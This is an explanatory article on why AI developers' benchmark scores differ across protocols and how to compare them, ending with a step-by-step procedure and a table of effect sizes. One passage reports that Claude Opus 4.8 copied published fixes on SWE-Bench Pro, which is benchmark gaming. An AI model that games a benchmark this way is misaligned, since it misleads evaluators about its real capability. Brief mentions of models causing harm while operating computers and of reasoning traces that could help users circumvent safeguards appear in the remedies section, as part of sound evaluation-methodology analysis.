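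Tables from two different companies are even harder to combine. Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 4 include three scores on a test called Agents' Last Exam v1.1, all above 71%. OpenAI's table lists Agents' Last Exam without a version number, and the highest score is Astra's 59.3%. The difference could come from better models, a revised test or both.

### Why SWE-Bench Pro scores diverge

Developers' own scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, also differ from those on Scale AI's standardised leaderboard. The experiments on this benchmark suggest several reasons for the difference.

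Access to the answers has the largest measured effect on scores. In Cursor's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 led Composer 2.5 by 12.4 points in the ordinary setup and by 19.0 in the strict one, which blocked access to the published fixes. Comparing Opus's score from the strict setup with Composer's from the ordinary one would have put Composer ahead by 1.7 points.

Asking an agent to reconsider its submissions can also add up to 12.7 points to a score, and changing the scaffold can add up to 7.5. These effects overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. Even so, differences in protocol alone could explain a ten-point gap between a standardised score and a developer's own score.

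### What developers publish

A reader can compare two developers' protocols only if both report the same benchmark. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements for 112 of these models highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they named 231. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. That leaves about 85 that at least two developers used. GPQA Diamond was among the few in wide use.

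Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks flexibly, more to tell a story of progress than as standardised measurements. The low overlap is consistent with this, but it also has innocent explanations. The sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need their own tests, and developers have good reason to replace a saturated benchmark with a new one.

The true overlap is probably smaller than these numbers, because Baack and colleagues counted variants such as "HumanEval" and "HumanEval Pass@1" as one benchmark unless the test itself was fundamentally different. They would therefore count Claude's reranked GPQA score and o3-mini's single-attempt score as results on a shared benchmark. They also left out model cards and technical reports, where developers often put the details of a test run, so the study doesn't measure how many protocols are public.

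McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources and found that 69% gave no token limit. At most 31% can therefore have stated all three of the token limit, the number of runs and the number of submissions allowed, and a careful comparison needs other settings as well.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

The easiest remedy is to publish scores for more than one protocol and label them, as Google does for single and multiple attempts and ARC Prize does for its two harnesses. This works only if the labels are accurate and stay with the scores when people copy them. Labels can easily be wrong, even in Google's own tables. Its model card heads one column "Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64K Extended Thinking", but according to a note, some tests used 32,000 or 16,000 thinking tokens and others used no extended thinking. A later table has a column for OpenAI's o3 at high effort, and its notes list GPQA and SWE-bench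 among the exceptions.

Independent reruns can avoid the mismatch because one organisation tests every model in the same way. They also stop companies from copying one another's doubtful figures. In February 2025, xAI's table of models without extended reasoning gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65.0% on GPQA, the figure Anthropic had published. Epoch AI's 16 runs had put the score at 55%. With Epoch's figure, Grok 3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been about 20 points instead of 10.

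However, an independent evaluator also has a protocol, and any bias in that protocol affects every score the evaluator publishes. Epoch AI acknowledges that its check of developers' GPQA scores couldn't detect systematic biases in its own method. Independent scores also tend to arrive after the launch, when most readers have already seen the developer's table. Outside evaluators lose interest in saturated benchmarks, where careful reruns would matter most because the gaps between models are smallest.

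Using the same scaffold for every agent removes one large source of difference between their scores, though not always in a neutral way. Even a simple question-and-answer test may need exceptions. Vals AI had to give GPT-4o an extra instruction to avoid formatting, because otherwise the rule for extracting answers didn't work with its replies. In one sense, GPT-4o was then taking a different test from the other models, but without the instruction its score would have measured its formatting.

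OpenAI, the strongest advocate of giving each model its own setup, uses a common one for some comparisons. To measure how often models cause harm while operating a computer, it ran its own models and its rivals' in a generic scaffold "for a fair comparison", without the protections its products normally have. GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0% in this test and GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. When OpenAI switched on one of those protections, an automatic review of the model's actions, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. The common setup is better for comparing the models, though it is further from what a customer would experience.

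Publishing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, would let outsiders find problems that scores don't reveal. Cursor discovered from transcripts that Opus 4.8 was copying fixes. But transcripts contain solutions, so later models may learn the answers from them in training. They can also contain a model's private reasoning, and Anthropic warned in 2025 that malicious users might study visible reasoning to find better ways around a model's safeguards. A developer with these worries could publish only a list of the tasks that the model passed and failed. The list would reveal almost nothing about the answers, but it would still allow paired comparisons and show which tasks the evaluator had left out.

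A reporting standard would address the missing settings by requiring evaluators to disclose the choices they have to make anyway, from the task set to the grader. It should be general, because so many benchmarks appear in only one release that a standard written for a particular benchmark would be of little use. But disclosure alone doesn't make scores comparable. OpenAI's BenchCAD footnote could satisfy a strict disclosure rule, and the scores would still come from two different tests. A standard would achieve more if it also required one run in a common configuration. Developers who object that this configuration handicaps their models could publish the score from their preferred setup next to it.

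### One developer's successive models

A company that compares its new model with its old one should test both the same way, since it controls both tests. These comparisons are often the best in a launch table. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, OpenAI reports scores for both of its models with one attempt and with four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra leads by more than 30 points in both cases, so the number of attempts can't explain the improvement.

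For other rows in the same table, including the one for ARC-AGI-3, the models were tested under less similar conditions. The FrontierCode footnote mentions extra instructions only for Astra, so Astra's 3.9-point lead over Sol on the extended version may come partly from those instructions.

Identical limits can also be unfair if only one of the models runs into them. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI explains that Sol's score is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's success rate is about seven times Sol's if Sol's score is 5.5%, and a little over three times if it is 11.5%. The improvement is very large in both cases, but the 5.5% score exaggerates it.

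A benchmark can also change between two of a company's own tables. In May 2025, Google's updated model card listed a score of 93.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MRCR, a test of finding information in long documents. In June, Google reported 58.0% for a newer version of the model. Google had switched to a harder version of the test and said so in a note, but a reader who missed the note could wrongly conclude that the model had become much worse.

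### A procedure for comparing two scores

1. Check that both scores come from the same tasks, including the version of the benchmark and the subset. If one comes from public tasks and the other from private ones, or if the version changed, stop.
2. Find out how many attempts each system made and how it chose its answer. Where possible, replace both scores with single-attempt scores.
3. For agents, compare the scaffold, the tools, the token and time limits, and access to the internet and the project's history.
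4. If some tasks are missing, work out the range of possible scores on the full set.
5. Estimate how much the remaining mismatches could be worth, and add the margin for chance. Trust the ranking only if the gap is larger than both together.
6. Check which model each mismatch favours. One that favours the lower-scoring model can't have created the other model's lead.

Two scores obtained under different protocols can still be ranked if the difference favored the lower-scoring model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-attempt score of 86.4% on GPQA Diamond was higher than Grok 3's score by majority vote, so Grok 3's extra attempts were no reason to doubt Gemini's lead.

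For the fifth step, the experiments on these benchmarks give rough sizes. They come from particular models, so they are guides rather than limits:

| Mismatch | Size in the experiments | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| One run against an average of several | no bias, but more error in the single run | compare, with a wider margin for chance |
| 477 or 484 tasks against all 500 | at most 3.7 points for a score of 80% | calculate the range |
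| Vote or reranking against one attempt, GPQA Diamond | about 1 to 7 points | use single-attempt scores, or trust only larger gaps |
| Reranking against one attempt, SWE-bench Verified | about 7 to 13 points | the same |
| Different scaffolds that work properly, leading models on SWE-bench Verified | usually under 5 points | trust only larger gaps |
| Different scaffolds, small open models | 20 points or more | don't compare the models |
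| Access to published fixes for one model only, SWE-Bench Pro | under 1 to about 21 points | don't compare |
| Different memory settings, ARC-AGI-3 | 36 to 80 points for GPT-6 Astra | don't compare |

If a developer hasn't disclosed an item, the reader should assume it could differ. On GPQA Diamond, an undisclosed prompt is probably harmless for a current model, but an undisclosed majority vote could easily determine which of two close scores is higher. On SWE-bench Verified, an undisclosed scaffold is enough to make a gap of three or four points meaningless.

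The SWE-bench Verified scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini can be compared after adjusting for two differences in how they were measured. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* gives 70.3% for Claude and 49.3% for o3-mini, a gap of 21 points. Claude's score comes from reranking, and using its single-attempt score of 63.7% reduces the gap to 14.4 points. Anthropic also left out 11 tasks, and OpenAI left out 23. On all 500 tasks, Claude would score between 62.3% and 64.5% and o3-mini between 47.0% and 51.6%, depending on how many of the omitted tasks each model solved. Claude would therefore still lead by at least 10.7 points, well beyond what chance would explain.

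The scaffolds still differ. OpenAI reports that o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless and 61% with an internal scaffold meant to bring out its maximum capability. The second figure corresponds to between 58.2% and 62.8% on the full set, which overlaps with Claude's range. A reader can therefore conclude that Claude in Anthropic's scaffold solved more tasks than o3-mini did in the setup behind OpenAI's headline score, but not whether Claude was the better model at repairing software.
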